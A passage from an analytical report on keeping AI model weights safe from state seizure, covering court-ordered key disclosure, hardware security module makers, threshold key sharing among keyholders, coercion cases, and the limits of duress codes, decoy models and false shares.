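Governments have used or tried most of these routes on other secrets.

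In 2013, the FBI wanted data about one user of Lavabit, an email service in Texas with about 400,000 customers. A court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the service's private encryption keys, which would have exposed every customer's traffic. He first supplied them as 11 pages of tiny print, so the court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy two days later. He closed the service immediately, but the FBI still had the keys.

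An appeals court upheld the penalties in 2014 because Levison had not properly raised his objections earlier, so it didn't decide whether the government may demand such keys. The case shows how quickly fines can force someone who holds a whole key alone to hand it over.

In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. The phone belonged to his employer, San Bernardino County, which had consented to the search. It could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Without that limit, a computer making a guess every 80 milliseconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in less than 15 minutes. The FBI couldn't write the software itself because the phone accepted only code that Apple had signed.

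Apple fought the order. Government lawyers replied that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead if it preferred, and they cited Lavabit. The FBI then got into the phone with help from an outside company and withdrew its request in March. No higher court ruled on whether the government can compel a maker to sign weaker software, but officials plainly understood that a maker's signature could remove a retry limit.

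In January 2025, the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, which ordered it to maintain a means of access to its encrypted cloud backups. The digital rights group EFF (2025) reports that Apple withdrew the encrypted backup feature in the UK instead of building a backdoor. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, Apple now holds the keys to the backups that the feature would have covered and can respond to legal requests for them.

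In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* then reported a new order, issued in September and limited to British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

The government tried to keep even the existence of the first case secret. On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). Keenan and Basri (*The Ticker Tape*, 2026) say this was the first time a British court or tribunal had confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), record that the parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK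 forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* notes that the ruling doesn't require the government to withdraw the notice, and the feature remains unavailable in Britain.

Official confirmation came 22 months after the first notice. Journalists had revealed the dispute much earlier, but a dispute with an HSM maker that has a few hundred business customers might attract less attention than one with Apple. Developers should assume that their supplier could be under an order it isn't allowed to mention.

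The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it and arranged for many of its machines to use ciphers they could break. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Most employees didn't know, and the full story came out only in 2020, when journalists obtained an internal CIA history.

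Switzerland's neutrality was part of Crypto AG's appeal, but the people who controlled its products were outside Switzerland. Secret owners don't need a court order, so the company has nothing to challenge. A developer who uses a standard public cipher avoids secret designs like Crypto AG's, but a dishonest module could still generate predictable keys. Ledger's researchers showed that they could alter an HSM's random number generator to make its keys predictable.

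Mixing randomness from several sources protects against predictable keys. In the earlier small-number arithmetic, if one module supplies 12 and another supplies 9, their sum is 21, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17. If the second module's number is predictable but the first is truly random and secret, nobody can predict the remainder. The developer has to combine the numbers on a machine that neither maker controls.

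### Can a maker give up its own power?

The HSMs that protect Apple customers' saved passwords destroy a customer's record after ten failed attempts to recover it. Apple says in its security guide that it has destroyed the administrative cards that permitted changes to the modules' firmware, and that any attempt to alter the firmware makes the modules delete their private key. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told a conference in 2016 that the company had put the cards through a blender.

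If the account is accurate, an order to change the firmware comes too late because nobody anywhere has the cards. This protection works even when every module is in the home state. But outsiders have to trust that Apple made no spare cards and that the modules have no other way to accept an update. Independent witnesses at the setup ceremony could provide some assurance about spare cards, but not about other ways to update the modules.

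The main drawback is that nobody can repair the modules. If researchers found another set of flaws like those Ledger found, the developer would have to move the weight key to new modules, and any function that can move a key could also be used to steal it. Moving the key should therefore require a full quorum. An attack like Ledger's, which ran code without credentials, wouldn't need Apple's cards.

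### Modules from several makers

A developer can avoid depending on one maker by encrypting the weight key twice and keeping each layer's key in a module from a different company. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for links between data centres, in which traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

Suppose a state has a 30 percent chance of compromising any given maker, and success with one doesn't affect its chances with the others. With two layers, its chance of opening both is 9 percent, but losing either module locks out the developer. A 2-of-3 scheme with three makers tolerates the loss of one module, but the state's chance rises to about 22 percent, which is still below the 30 percent for a single maker.

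In practice, the risks of using different products are connected. The products may contain the same chip or software library, as Infineon's customers found. One maker can also answer to more than one government. Entrust's nShield modules, for example, come from nCipher, a British company that the American company Entrust bought in 2019. Running several products also means more training, more updates to check and more ways to make a mistake.

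If all the modules are in one country, using foreign makers still helps because the home state can't directly order them to sign firmware. It would have to persuade another government, infiltrate the company or find a flaw. But its agents can take every module to the same laboratory, so the developer loses the protection of spreading the modules across several places. Every unlocking also removes both layers of encryption, and the server that loads the weights holds them in plaintext however many companies made the modules.

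### Open designs and public logs

An open design lets outside experts examine a module's circuits and source code. With a reproducible build, they can also confirm that the firmware matches the published code. This makes it harder to hide a function that exports the key, but it doesn't stop the maker from signing different firmware later or prove that the chip matches the published design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. They recommend inspecting critical components with methods such as X-rays, but this is expensive and can miss a small change. A state laboratory can also study the open design, although it could probably reverse-engineer a closed one.

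A public firmware log guards against secret updates. The maker must add the fingerprint of every version to a public list that nobody can secretly edit, and the module accepts a version only with proof that it is on the list. Apple uses this approach for its Private Cloud Compute servers, where a customer's device sends data only to machines that attest to running publicly logged software. Keyholders could likewise require a module to attest to running logged firmware before they release their shares.

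With such a log, a government can't secretly force the maker to sign a special version for one seized module, because the fingerprint would become public. Someone still has to examine each version, since a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the code does. Urgent repairs would also have to wait for the log, and for inspection if the keyholders insist on it. The module should require signatures from several independent witnesses, some outside the country, so that a state can't cut it off from the internet and present it with a false log.

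The log protects only against firmware changes made in secret. A home state willing to act openly can order a domestic maker to publish the new firmware and install it the same day. The developer can defeat such an order by choosing a module that erases its keys if the firmware changes without the keyholders' approval. The state would then have to attack the hardware or get the keyholders to approve the change.

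## Will keyholders give up their shares when ordered or detained?

If the state can't break the hardware, it has to get the shares from the keyholders. One person may refuse for years, as Francis Rawls did in an American jail, but the state needs only enough keyholders to meet the threshold. A 3-of-5 scheme therefore protects the weights better than a single keyholder if most people resist, but worse if most give in.

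When the state uses a court order, judges, lawyers and often a maximum sentence for refusing limit what it can do to a keyholder, while agents acting outside the law can hold people in secret and threaten their families. Lawful orders may still work better on some keyholders, because a person who would resist a kidnapper may think it right to obey a court.

### Contempt of court

A US court can order a keyholder to produce his share. If he refuses, the judge can hold him in civil contempt and fine him every day or jail him until he hands it over. He doesn't get a criminal trial, because the sanctions are meant to make him comply rather than to punish him.

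Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, spent more than four years in custody after failing to decrypt his hard drives. Investigators suspected him of keeping child sexual abuse images, and a magistrate judge ordered him to decrypt his devices. According to a summary of *United States v. Apple Mac Pro Computer* (2020), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, he unlocked an iPhone but said he couldn't remember the passwords for his hard drives. He was jailed on 30 September 2015 and still hadn't supplied the passwords when the Third Circuit ordered his release in February 2020. Federal law limits the confinement of an uncooperative witness to 18 months, and JURIST's *Federal appeals court orders release of man held in jail* (2020) reports that the court counted him as one. The law firm Post & Schell points out that the court didn't say he had a right to refuse.

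Rawls had a strong reason to stay silent, since unlocking the drives might have led to a much longer time in prison. A keyholder who is protecting his employer's model has less to lose by giving up his share. But if he refused for 18 months, the model would probably have lost much of its lead by the time he got out.

The 18-month limit doesn't cover every refusal. Martin Armstrong, an American financier, spent about seven years in jail from 2000 because he didn't hand over gold, coins and antiquities worth about $15 million. An appeals court in New York ruled that the limit didn't protect him because the order concerned property, not information. A share is a number, so it looks like information, but officials could argue that the smart card containing it is company property.

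### The privilege against self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves. To invoke it, a keyholder has to show that the government is forcing him to communicate something and that doing so could help convict him of a crime. The Supreme Court has contrasted surrendering the key to a strongbox with revealing a wall safe's combination, which exists in the owner's mind. A card that stores a share resembles the key, and its PIN resembles the combination.

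Handing over an object can also count as testimony, because it admits that the object exists and that the person has it. Under an exception for "foregone conclusions", the admission doesn't count as testimony if the government already knows those facts, and a company's list of keyholders would make them easy to prove. Courts disagree about how the exception applies to decryption, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Apple Macpro Computer* (2017), an earlier ruling against Rawls, cites a decision by another appeals court that treated decryption as testimony and found that the government hadn't shown that the exception applied.

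Most keyholders would struggle to rely on the privilege against self-incrimination because they haven't committed a crime. If unlocking a model doesn't incriminate them, the privilege doesn't apply. If it does, prosecutors can grant immunity, which stops them from using the forced testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the keyholder. Immunity can ruin an ordinary prosecution, but that matters little to a state that wants the model rather than a conviction.

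Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if this incriminates him personally. A court would probably treat a key share on a company card the same way. A memorised PIN is better protected, because an earlier ruling lets a custodian refuse to answer incriminating questions about where missing records are.

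### Britain's key-disclosure offence

In Britain, the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets authorities serve a notice requiring a person to make encrypted information readable or disclose the key. Knowingly failing to comply is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, or five if the notice rests on national security or the case involves child indecency. A demand for the weights of an advanced model would probably cite national security.

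A keyholder who claims to have lost his share needs evidence. Under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, if prosecutors show that he once had the key, the court presumes that he still has it unless he produces enough evidence to raise the issue. Prosecutors must then disprove his claim beyond reasonable doubt. A disclosure notice can also require secrecy, with up to five years in prison for telling others, so the first keyholder to receive one might not be free to warn the rest.

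British courts have given the privilege against self-incrimination little weight here. In 2008 two men charged with conspiring to breach a terrorism control order challenged notices requiring them to disclose their encryption keys. The Court of Appeal ruled against them, in a judgment available from the National Archives. It compared an encryption key to the key of a locked drawer, which exists whether or not its owner wants to cooperate.

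### Can someone with one share comply?

A keyholder in a 3-of-5 scheme can't decrypt the weights alone, so he can't obey an order to decrypt them. In the United States he would have a defence to civil contempt, but he would have to show that he can't comply. The Supreme Court set that burden in *United States v. Rylander*, which the Third Circuit cited against Rawls. The documents describing the scheme would help the keyholder meet it.

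But officials can instead order a keyholder to hand over his share, which he is able to do. They can send the same order to the other four keyholders or, as described earlier, to the company's management. British law defines a key as data that gives access "with or without other keys", which seems to include a share. A person must disclose his own key even if he can't open the information without someone else's. Destroying the share after an order arrives could bring a charge of obstruction.

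If the keyholders respect the courts, then, a lawful order will probably obtain enough shares once they run out of appeals.

### Detaining employees to move a company

States have also detained or threatened employees to make their companies act. On 1 March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, hadn't supplied messages for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it didn't have the information. An appeals judge released Dzodan the next day, and the investigators didn't get the messages.

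In September 2021 Russia wanted Google and Apple to remove an app that helped voters support opposition candidates. The *Washington Post* later reported that agents went to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the agents found her room and told her the deadline still applied. Apple's main representative in the city had a similar experience. Within hours, both companies had made the app unavailable in Russia.

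Nigeria detained two executives of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2024 after they travelled there for talks. Officials reportedly wanted data about the exchange's 100 largest Nigerian users and six months of transactions. One of the executives, Nadeem Anjarwalla, escaped in March, but the other, Tigran Gambaryan, remained in custody until October. Binance stopped trading in Nigeria's currency soon after the arrests. It isn't clear whether the government got all the data it wanted.

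These well-known cases don't show how often such pressure works, because companies that gave in quietly may never have appeared in the news. They do suggest that the outcome depends on what the company is able to do. Google and Apple could remove an app within hours, whereas WhatsApp said it didn't have the messages. An AI company whose keyholders can unlock the weights is in much the same position as Google. The state can also pressure keyholders without detaining them, by jailing another employee and telling them he will go free when they cooperate.

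### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

The largest body of data on people physically pressured to give up keys comes from robberies. Security researchers call these "wrench attacks", after a cartoon about using a $5 wrench to get a password instead of breaking the encryption. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) covers 105 attacks on cryptocurrency owners that news outlets reported between December 2014 and October 2023. The attackers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six is unknown. Attacks usually failed because the wallet was empty, the victim gave false credentials, or the victim refused.

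Attackers succeeded in about 71 percent of the cases with a known outcome. The true rate could be higher or lower, because victims seldom report these crimes. Interviewees described 11 attacks, and victims had reported only two of them to the police. Technical experience didn't protect people from attack.

In five of the 105 cases, corrupt police officers in India, Ukraine and Nigeria took victims to police stations and used false accusations to extort cryptocurrency from them. These cases come closest to coercion by a state, although the officers wanted money for themselves and presumably had to hide what they were doing.

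The number of attacks has since grown. The security company CertiK verified 72 in 2025, 75 percent more than in 2024 (*2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*). The analytics company Chainalysis estimates that attackers took about $30 million in the first part of 2026. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a total of $107 million when failed and blocked attempts are included.

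Six of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues studied were primarily murders, and Fortune (2025) reports that kidnappers seeking a ransom cut off a finger of the cofounder of a Paris wallet company. Attackers also increasingly target people close to the owner. Chainalysis found that relatives or acquaintances were targets in about 25 to 30 percent of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021, according to *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers* (Moyo, 2026). A developer who gives someone a share therefore also puts that person's family at risk.

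### How a threshold changes the odds

Suppose the state can reach all five keyholders in a 3-of-5 scheme and each yields with probability p, independently of the others. The state succeeds if three, four or five of them yield. There are ten ways to choose three people from five and five ways to choose four, so its chance of success is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.3, the state obtains at least three of the five shares with probability 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or about 0.16. A single keyholder would yield with probability 0.3, so the threshold almost halves the risk. If p is 0.5, the risk is the same under both arrangements. If p is 0.9, the state succeeds about 99 percent of the time against the group and 90 percent of the time against one person. The group does worse under strong pressure because three of the five would have to resist, which is very unlikely when few people do.

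Raising the threshold improves these odds but makes the key easier to lose. The last column below assumes that each keyholder has a 5 percent chance of dying, losing his share or becoming unreachable before the group can replace him.

| Scheme | State succeeds if p = 0.3 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.9 | Chance of losing the key by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 30% | 50% | 90% | 5% |
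| 3-of-5 | 16% | 50% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 3% | 19% | 92% | 2% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.2% | 3% | 59% | 23% |

If all five keyholders have to cooperate, a state that can make nine people in ten give up their shares will still usually get all five. The developer also has almost a one in four chance of losing the model without any attack.

Nobody knows the right value of p for a state. The 71 percent from the robberies is a poor guide, because a robber has perhaps a few hours and has to avoid the police, while a state can hold people for months. Research on key recovery offers little help. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) surveyed 77 systems for recovering cryptographic keys and found only three with user studies.

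The probability p that a detained keyholder has given in rises with time. If each has a 5 percent chance of giving in during any week, about 40 percent will have done so after ten weeks and 74 percent after six months. The state's chance of opening a 3-of-5 scheme rises from about 32 percent at ten weeks to 88 percent at six months. A scheme that would probably survive a short crisis can therefore still fail if the government holds the keyholders for months.

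### When the state arrests everyone at once

The calculation assumed that keyholders' decisions are independent. But colleagues get similar legal advice, fear the same government and read the same news. If a court rules that one of them has to comply, the other four know they would probably lose in court too.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the government is ruthless and each keyholder yields with probability 0.9, and a 75 percent chance that it applies only mild pressure and p is 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the state's chance of getting enough shares in a 3-of-5 scheme rises from 16 percent to about 25 percent, because it nearly always succeeds when it is ruthless. In a 5-of-5 scheme, its chance rises from 0.2 percent to about 15 percent, so most of the apparent benefit of a high threshold came from assuming that keyholders yield independently.

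Interrogators can make the keyholders' decisions depend on each other even more. They can arrest all five on the same morning, keep them apart and tell each one that the others have yielded. A keyholder who believes that three colleagues have already given up their shares will think that refusing can't protect the weights and can only make things worse for him, so he may give in even though nobody else has.

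This lie has a weakness, because a state that already had three shares wouldn't need a fourth. The keyholders can agree in advance to treat any request for a share as a sign that the state doesn't yet have enough. An interrogator could get around this by claiming to have two shares and need only one more, or by saying that cooperation will count in the keyholder's favour at trial. Access to a lawyer who can talk to the other keyholders' lawyers would help more, but the state would have to allow it.

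### Remedies and what they cost

A developer could keep the keyholders' identities secret so that the state can't find and arrest them. Eight of the ten people whom Ordekian and colleagues interviewed recommended keeping a low profile, and 27 of the 105 victims in the news reports were known figures in the cryptocurrency world. But somebody must be able to contact the keyholders when the model needs unlocking. A court can order that person to name them, and investigators can look for them in travel, payroll and telephone records. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that key recovery systems generally protect such records poorly.

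Secrecy also makes it harder for keyholders to recognise one another and for the group to notice that one of them has died. It can put them in more danger, too. If a well-known law professor disappears, journalists will probably ask why, but few people would connect the arrest of an unknown keyholder with an AI model.

A developer can give shares to institutions, such as banks, universities and law firms, instead of individuals. An institution survives the death of any employee, so the developer is less likely to lose the key. It also has lawyers to challenge an improper demand. But it has licences, bank accounts and staff to protect. It might resist an unofficial threat more firmly than an individual would, but it would almost certainly obey a final court order. Many institutions require two officers to approve a sensitive action, and Becerra Sanchez and colleagues point out that an attacker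 can satisfy this rule by coercing both. Such coercion would endanger employees who may not have known that their job carried this risk.

Enforced delays have worked against robbers. In two of the cases Ordekian and colleagues studied, victims made transfers under duress, but the exchange held the transfers for 24 hours, which gave the victims time to report and stop them. Tom's Hardware reports growing interest in locks that prevent cryptocurrency owners from transferring money instantly. Similarly, after a quorum approved unlocking the weights, a security module could notify every keyholder and wait two weeks, during which any of them could cancel.

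The robbery victims were free to act once the attackers had left, but a state can hold keyholders for the whole two weeks. The delay then helps only if someone outside can cancel the request, go to court or tell the press. The state's technicians might also tamper with the module's clock. A cryptographic method called a time-lock puzzle doesn't need a clock. The shares reveal only the starting point of a long calculation. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. A faster chip does, so the designers can't set the delay precisely.

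Any such delay also applies to the developer. A two-week wait may be acceptable for an archived model, but it would be unworkable for servers that restart every day. The delay might also lead captors to hold the keyholders longer, since they wouldn't want to release anyone before they knew that the shares worked.

Finally, the developer can prevent each keyholder from using his share alone. Suppose every share in a 3-of-5 scheme is itself split between a person and an institution, and each gives in independently with probability 0.9. The state then gets any given share with probability 0.81, and its chance of opening the scheme falls from 99 percent to about 95. With the same 5 percent risk of loss for each person and institution, the chance of losing the key by accident rises from 0.1 percent to 0.8. This is a small gain against strong pressure, and it doubles the number of participants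 the state might threaten. Kacsmar and colleagues describe a similar safeguard in Shatter Secrets, the tool for travellers described earlier. The owner encrypts the friends' shares with a key on a second device, so the friends can't open anything without him. If an AI company held that extra key, its home state could order management to produce it.

A keyholder who can't open the model may be in more danger, because he can't end his detention by cooperating. Dzodan went to jail over messages that WhatsApp said it didn't have. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallets requiring several signatures could let a victim plausibly claim he can't transfer the money, but this protects him only if the attacker believes him and doesn't go looking for the other signatories. Some owners prepare a decoy wallet or a duress code, which the next section examines for model weights. Publishing the rules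 of a custody scheme would make a keyholder's claim easier to believe, but the state would also learn how many more people it has to detain.

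## Do duress codes and false shares work for model weights?

A detained keyholder could pretend to cooperate by handing over a false share or entering a duress code, which appears to work but opens a decoy, raises an alarm or destroys the key. These tricks work best when coercers can't tell whether the credential did what they wanted. A state that demands model weights can usually tell, because it can run whatever it receives.

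### The definition from electronic voting

Research on internet voting has an exact definition of a successful lie to a coercer. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2002) calls a voting scheme coercion-resistant if a coercer can't tell whether a voter has obeyed him, even if he demands her secret key or orders her not to vote.

In their scheme, each voter receives a secret credential when she registers. If someone demands it, she hands over a fake that looks identical and later votes with the real one. The election authorities accept ballots with either kind of credential, compare the credentials with the electoral roll in encrypted form, and discard the ballots with fakes. It takes a majority of the authorities to tell a fake credential from a real one.

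The formal test is a game that starts with a coin toss. On heads, the voter gives the coercer a fake key and secretly casts her own ballot. On tails, she gives him the real key and doesn't vote. The coercer can cast ballots with the key, then sees the election result and guesses how the coin landed. The scheme passes if he does at most negligibly better than someone who learns only the vote totals.

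Vote totals alone can sometimes expose a voter. If the coercer ordered her to abstain and knows that all 100 other voters will take part, a total of 101 shows that she disobeyed. Juels and colleagues therefore assume that the coercer is uncertain about how other people will behave. They also assume that he can't intercept the credential at registration, trace ballots to voters or watch the voter continuously, and that he controls only a minority of the authorities.

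A fake voting credential works because someone coercing the voter can't tell from the final tally that the vote wasn't counted. But if a keyholder supplies a fake key for model weights, the file decrypts to gibberish, and the state knows immediately that something is wrong.

### Panic passwords

A panic password secretly signals to a system that someone is forcing the user to log in. In *Panic Passwords*, Clark and Hengartner assume that the coercer knows how the system works, watches what the user types and can make her log in repeatedly. He can also make her write down all her passwords, then choose among them at random himself.

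Many burglar alarms use two codes. Both turn off the alarm, but the panic code also calls the police. An intruder can't avoid the police by making the owner enter both codes, because one of them is the panic code. If he picks one of the two at random, there is a 50 percent chance that the police won't be called.

Two codes work less well at a cash machine that dispenses marked notes when someone enters the panic code. A robber can demand two withdrawals with different codes, and one of them will give him clean money. Clark and Hengartner suggest locking the account whenever someone uses two different codes within a short period, in either order, so that the lock doesn't reveal which code was real. This works if the robber has to leave before the account unlocks.

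One proposal for resisting a coercer who can wait is to give the victim a practically endless supply of panic passwords. Her real password might be five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words would work as a panic password.

A home state can wait, and it may also control the system that receives the code. Clark and Hengartner assume in their schemes that this system is trustworthy and isn't working with the coercer. The server has to distinguish panic codes from real ones, so a state that has seized it may be able to tell them apart too.

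The keyholder also needs a chance to enter the code. *On Deniability and Duress*, a blog post in favour of such codes, discusses a Minnesota ruling that police may take a suspect's fingerprint to unlock a device. If a keyholder's token opens with a fingerprint, agents may be able to unlock it without giving him a chance to enter a duress code.

### Deniable encryption

*Deniable Encryption* (Canetti, Dwork and colleagues) considers a coercer who already has an encrypted message and demands the original message and the key. Encryption is deniable if the sender can produce false secrets that make the encrypted message look like an encryption of something else.

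The simplest example is the one-time pad, which adds a random key to the message. In the arithmetic used earlier, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, a message of 11 and a key of 9 add up to 20, which leaves 3. To claim that the message was 4, the sender hands over 16 as the key, because 4 + 16 also leaves 3. The coercer can't tell that 16 is false, since every key was equally likely.

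However, the key has to be as long as the message. A 2-terabyte model would need a 2-terabyte key, which would defeat the purpose of splitting a short key instead of the weights.

The sender can also prepare a decoy in advance by encrypting a harmless message under a second key and storing it with the real message. For model weights, the decoy must be a complete second model, and each additional decoy adds to the encrypted data.

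Canetti and colleagues assume that the coercer can't read the data on the sender's computer and didn't approach her before she sent the message. A state that searches the machine where the developer encrypted the weights may find the real key or a record of the decoy. Coerced keyholders would also have to tell the same story, with each supplying a share of the same decoy key. If they were held in separate cells, they would need to have arranged this before their arrest.

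### Keys that people don't know they know

A keyholder can't reveal a secret he isn't aware of. *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea with a computer game in which circles fell down six columns and the player pressed the matching key as each one reached the bottom. Most of the circles followed a hidden 30-step sequence, chosen from about 248 billion possibilities. Training took 30 to 45 minutes.

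To authenticate, players had to do better on the sequence they had trained on than on two unfamiliar ones. Immediately after training, 35 participants hit an average of 79.2 percent of the circles in the trained sequence and 70.6 percent in the others. They rated the trained sequence only slightly more familiar, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 5.15, and the researchers concluded that the participants couldn't have recited it.

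The game identified groups better than individuals. Only 25 of the 35 participants showed a statistically reliable advantage on their own sequence. In separate groups, 15 of 32 did after one week, and 49 of 80 did after two weeks with a test twice as long. If five keyholders each had a 61 percent chance of passing, as in the two-week group, the chance that at least three would pass is only about 70 percent.

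In *Implicit Passwords*, Schneier (2012) liked the direction of the research but thought people wouldn't spend 45 minutes learning a password. That would be a small burden for the keyholders of an expensive model. A greater problem is that an attacker can make the keyholder take the test. The system is designed to stop the attacker from taking it himself in front of a guard who checks for cheating. A state that has seized the building also controls the guard, and it may find the sequence on the server, which has to store it to run the test.

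### Decoy models

A duress code has to unlock a decoy model that the state will accept as the real one. If the real model is already in public use, officials can save thousands of its answers before the raid and later ask the model they receive the same questions. Suppose the real model answers 90 percent of test questions correctly and the decoy answers 80 percent. On 500 questions, the expected scores are 450 and 400, and chance typically moves either score by fewer than ten, so an afternoon of testing would expose the decoy.

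The developer could use a better decoy, but a model good enough to pass these tests would give the state most of what it wanted. An older model from the same company would have the right style and perhaps the right size, but officials could notice that it performs worse. They could also demand another code and compare the two models. Clark and Hengartner describe the same problem for false data and leave a general solution to future work.

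A decoy is more likely to fool the state if outsiders have never used the real model. Even then, the state may have test results from the developer's computers, and it can question the employees who ran the tests. The decoy might gain the developer a few hours or days while officials check it.

### Silent alarms

A silent alarm doesn't have to fool anyone about the model, but it needs a recipient who can act on it. The recipient might shut down servers, ask a court for help or warn keyholders abroad. If every recipient is also within the state's reach, its agents can arrest them or order them to keep quiet.

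The alarm is most useful when agents approach the first keyholder in secret, because after an open raid colleagues and lawyers already know what has happened. If agents secretly make three keyholders each write down a real code and a panic code, then choose one from each pair at random, they have a one in eight chance of avoiding every panic code.

Agents can improve those odds by moving a seized module to a room with no network connection and having the keyholders enter their codes there. The keyholders can counter this by treating silence as an alarm. Each might send the others a signed message every day, and they would assume that anyone who missed two days was in trouble. Illness and lost phones would cause false alarms, so the group's response should be easy to reverse.

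### Destruction codes

Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, has offered a start-up password that makes the data on a disk unreadable by erasing the stored key material needed to decrypt it. According to the Kali Linux project, a user who has backed up that material can restore the data later, and the project recommends this for travel. An investigator who has the backup, or who copied the disk before asking for the password, can also restore the data.

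In Parabola's *Feature Request #2282*, a discussion of the same idea on another Linux project's website, one commenter suggests that a user could claim to have forgotten his password and enter the destruction code as a guess. This works only if investigators let him guess on the original disk instead of a copy.

A state can copy the encrypted weights before it questions any keyholders, so they would then have to destroy the key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, at least three of them would have to erase their shares, including any backups.

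A destruction code is more promising in a hardware security module (HSM), because agents can't easily copy the key out of it first. Clark and Hengartner find that two codes work even against a persistent coercer when the panic reaction can't be reversed and the coercer wants to avoid it. A state that wants the model would have to accept that any code it is given might erase the key. But if agents disconnect one of the company's backup modules before they ask for a code, that module's copy of the key survives. Erasing the key also doesn't affect any plaintext weights outside the modules.

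A developer could close part of this gap by keeping the key in only one module, but any one keyholder could then destroy the model by mistake or in anger. If each of five keyholders has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year, the developer has about a 22 percent chance of losing the model within five years. Requiring two keyholders for destruction reduces that risk, but then a detained keyholder can't use the code alone.

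### False shares

A keyholder could also give the state a wrong number and claim it is his share. For example, suppose a 3-of-5 scheme has the secret 11 and again uses remainders after division by 17. The dealer draws the curve f(x) = 11 + 3x + 4x², which gives keyholders 1 to 5 the shares 1, 16, 5, 2 and 7.

The state detains keyholders 1, 2 and 3. The first two tell the truth, but keyholder 3 gives his share as 9 when it is really 5. For these three, the secret is 3 times the first share, minus 3 times the second, plus the third. The state calculates 3 − 48 + 9 = −36, which is 15 modulo 17. Any three points fit some curve of this kind, so the state can't detect the lie from the arithmetic. But 15 doesn't open the encrypted weights, so the state knows that at least one share is false, though not which one.

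The state then detains keyholder 4, who truthfully gives his share as 2. It can now try every group of three:

| Keyholders | Key obtained | Opens the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 15 | No |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 11 | Yes |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 3 | No |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 13 | No |

The state gets the model and learns that keyholder 3 lied. His lie protected the weights no better than silence would have, because either way the state needed one more honest keyholder. If the state can detain all five keyholders, the weights stay protected only if at least three lie or refuse, because a computer can try all ten groups of three shares in almost no time.

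Honest keyholders need a way to find bad shares too. If a damaged card produces a wrong number after a power failure, the company has to know whose card to replace. The dealer can make shares checkable by publishing commitments. He picks a base g in a number system whose exponents repeat every 17 steps, and publishes g¹¹, g³ and g⁴, one for each number in the formula for the curve. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work back from these to the secret. To check keyholder 3's share, anyone can combine the commitments into g^(11 + 3×3 + 4×9), or g⁵⁶, which equals g⁵. A share of 9 gives g⁹, which doesn't match.

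With these numbers, an interrogator can expose keyholder 3 before detaining anyone else. The developer could keep the commitments secret and leave the checking to a few trusted people, much as Juels and colleagues let only a majority of the authorities identify fake credentials. The state would then take longer to find out which keyholder lied, but honest keyholders would depend on those people to repair a failed recovery. The state also still has the encrypted weights, so it can test whether a key works.

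### What happens to the keyholder

A coercer who knows that duress codes exist may not believe a keyholder who complies, and a keyholder who has no duress code can't prove it. Canetti and colleagues point out that someone who can open a message in several ways can't prove that any version is genuine, even if she wants to. Model weights are easier to verify, so suspicion may end once the state has a working model, but honest keyholders are in danger until then. In the example, keyholders 1 and 2 told the truth, but without commitments they couldn't prove it when the key turned out to be wrong.

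Destruction also carries a legal risk. Destroying property to prevent its lawful seizure can bring up to five years in prison under US federal law, and prosecutors might apply this to a module or a card. Captors acting outside the law may punish the keyholder for the loss of the model.

### Freezing the key

Keyholders can still use a duress code to freeze the weight key. When one keyholder enters the code, the HSM stops releasing the key until a larger quorum lifts the freeze. The state may notice, so the code wouldn't pass the voting researchers' test, but the people it has detained can't reverse the freeze by themselves. Keyholders abroad can do something similar without an HSM by refusing to use their shares after an alarm or a missed message.

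A freeze blocks the next release of the key, which a state might need to restart a captured cluster or open a newer model. It doesn't affect weights that servers have already loaded or copied. The group can reverse a freeze, so a false alarm causes an interruption instead of a permanent loss, and the developer can safely give the code to every keyholder. A court could still punish someone who used the code to defy an order.

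The state could also use the freeze to keep a model out of use, since officials only have to make one keyholder enter the duress code. The developer therefore needs a quorum that can lift the freeze without that keyholder. If the state can detain the whole quorum, it can lift the freeze too, so the quorum must require at least one person the state can't reach.

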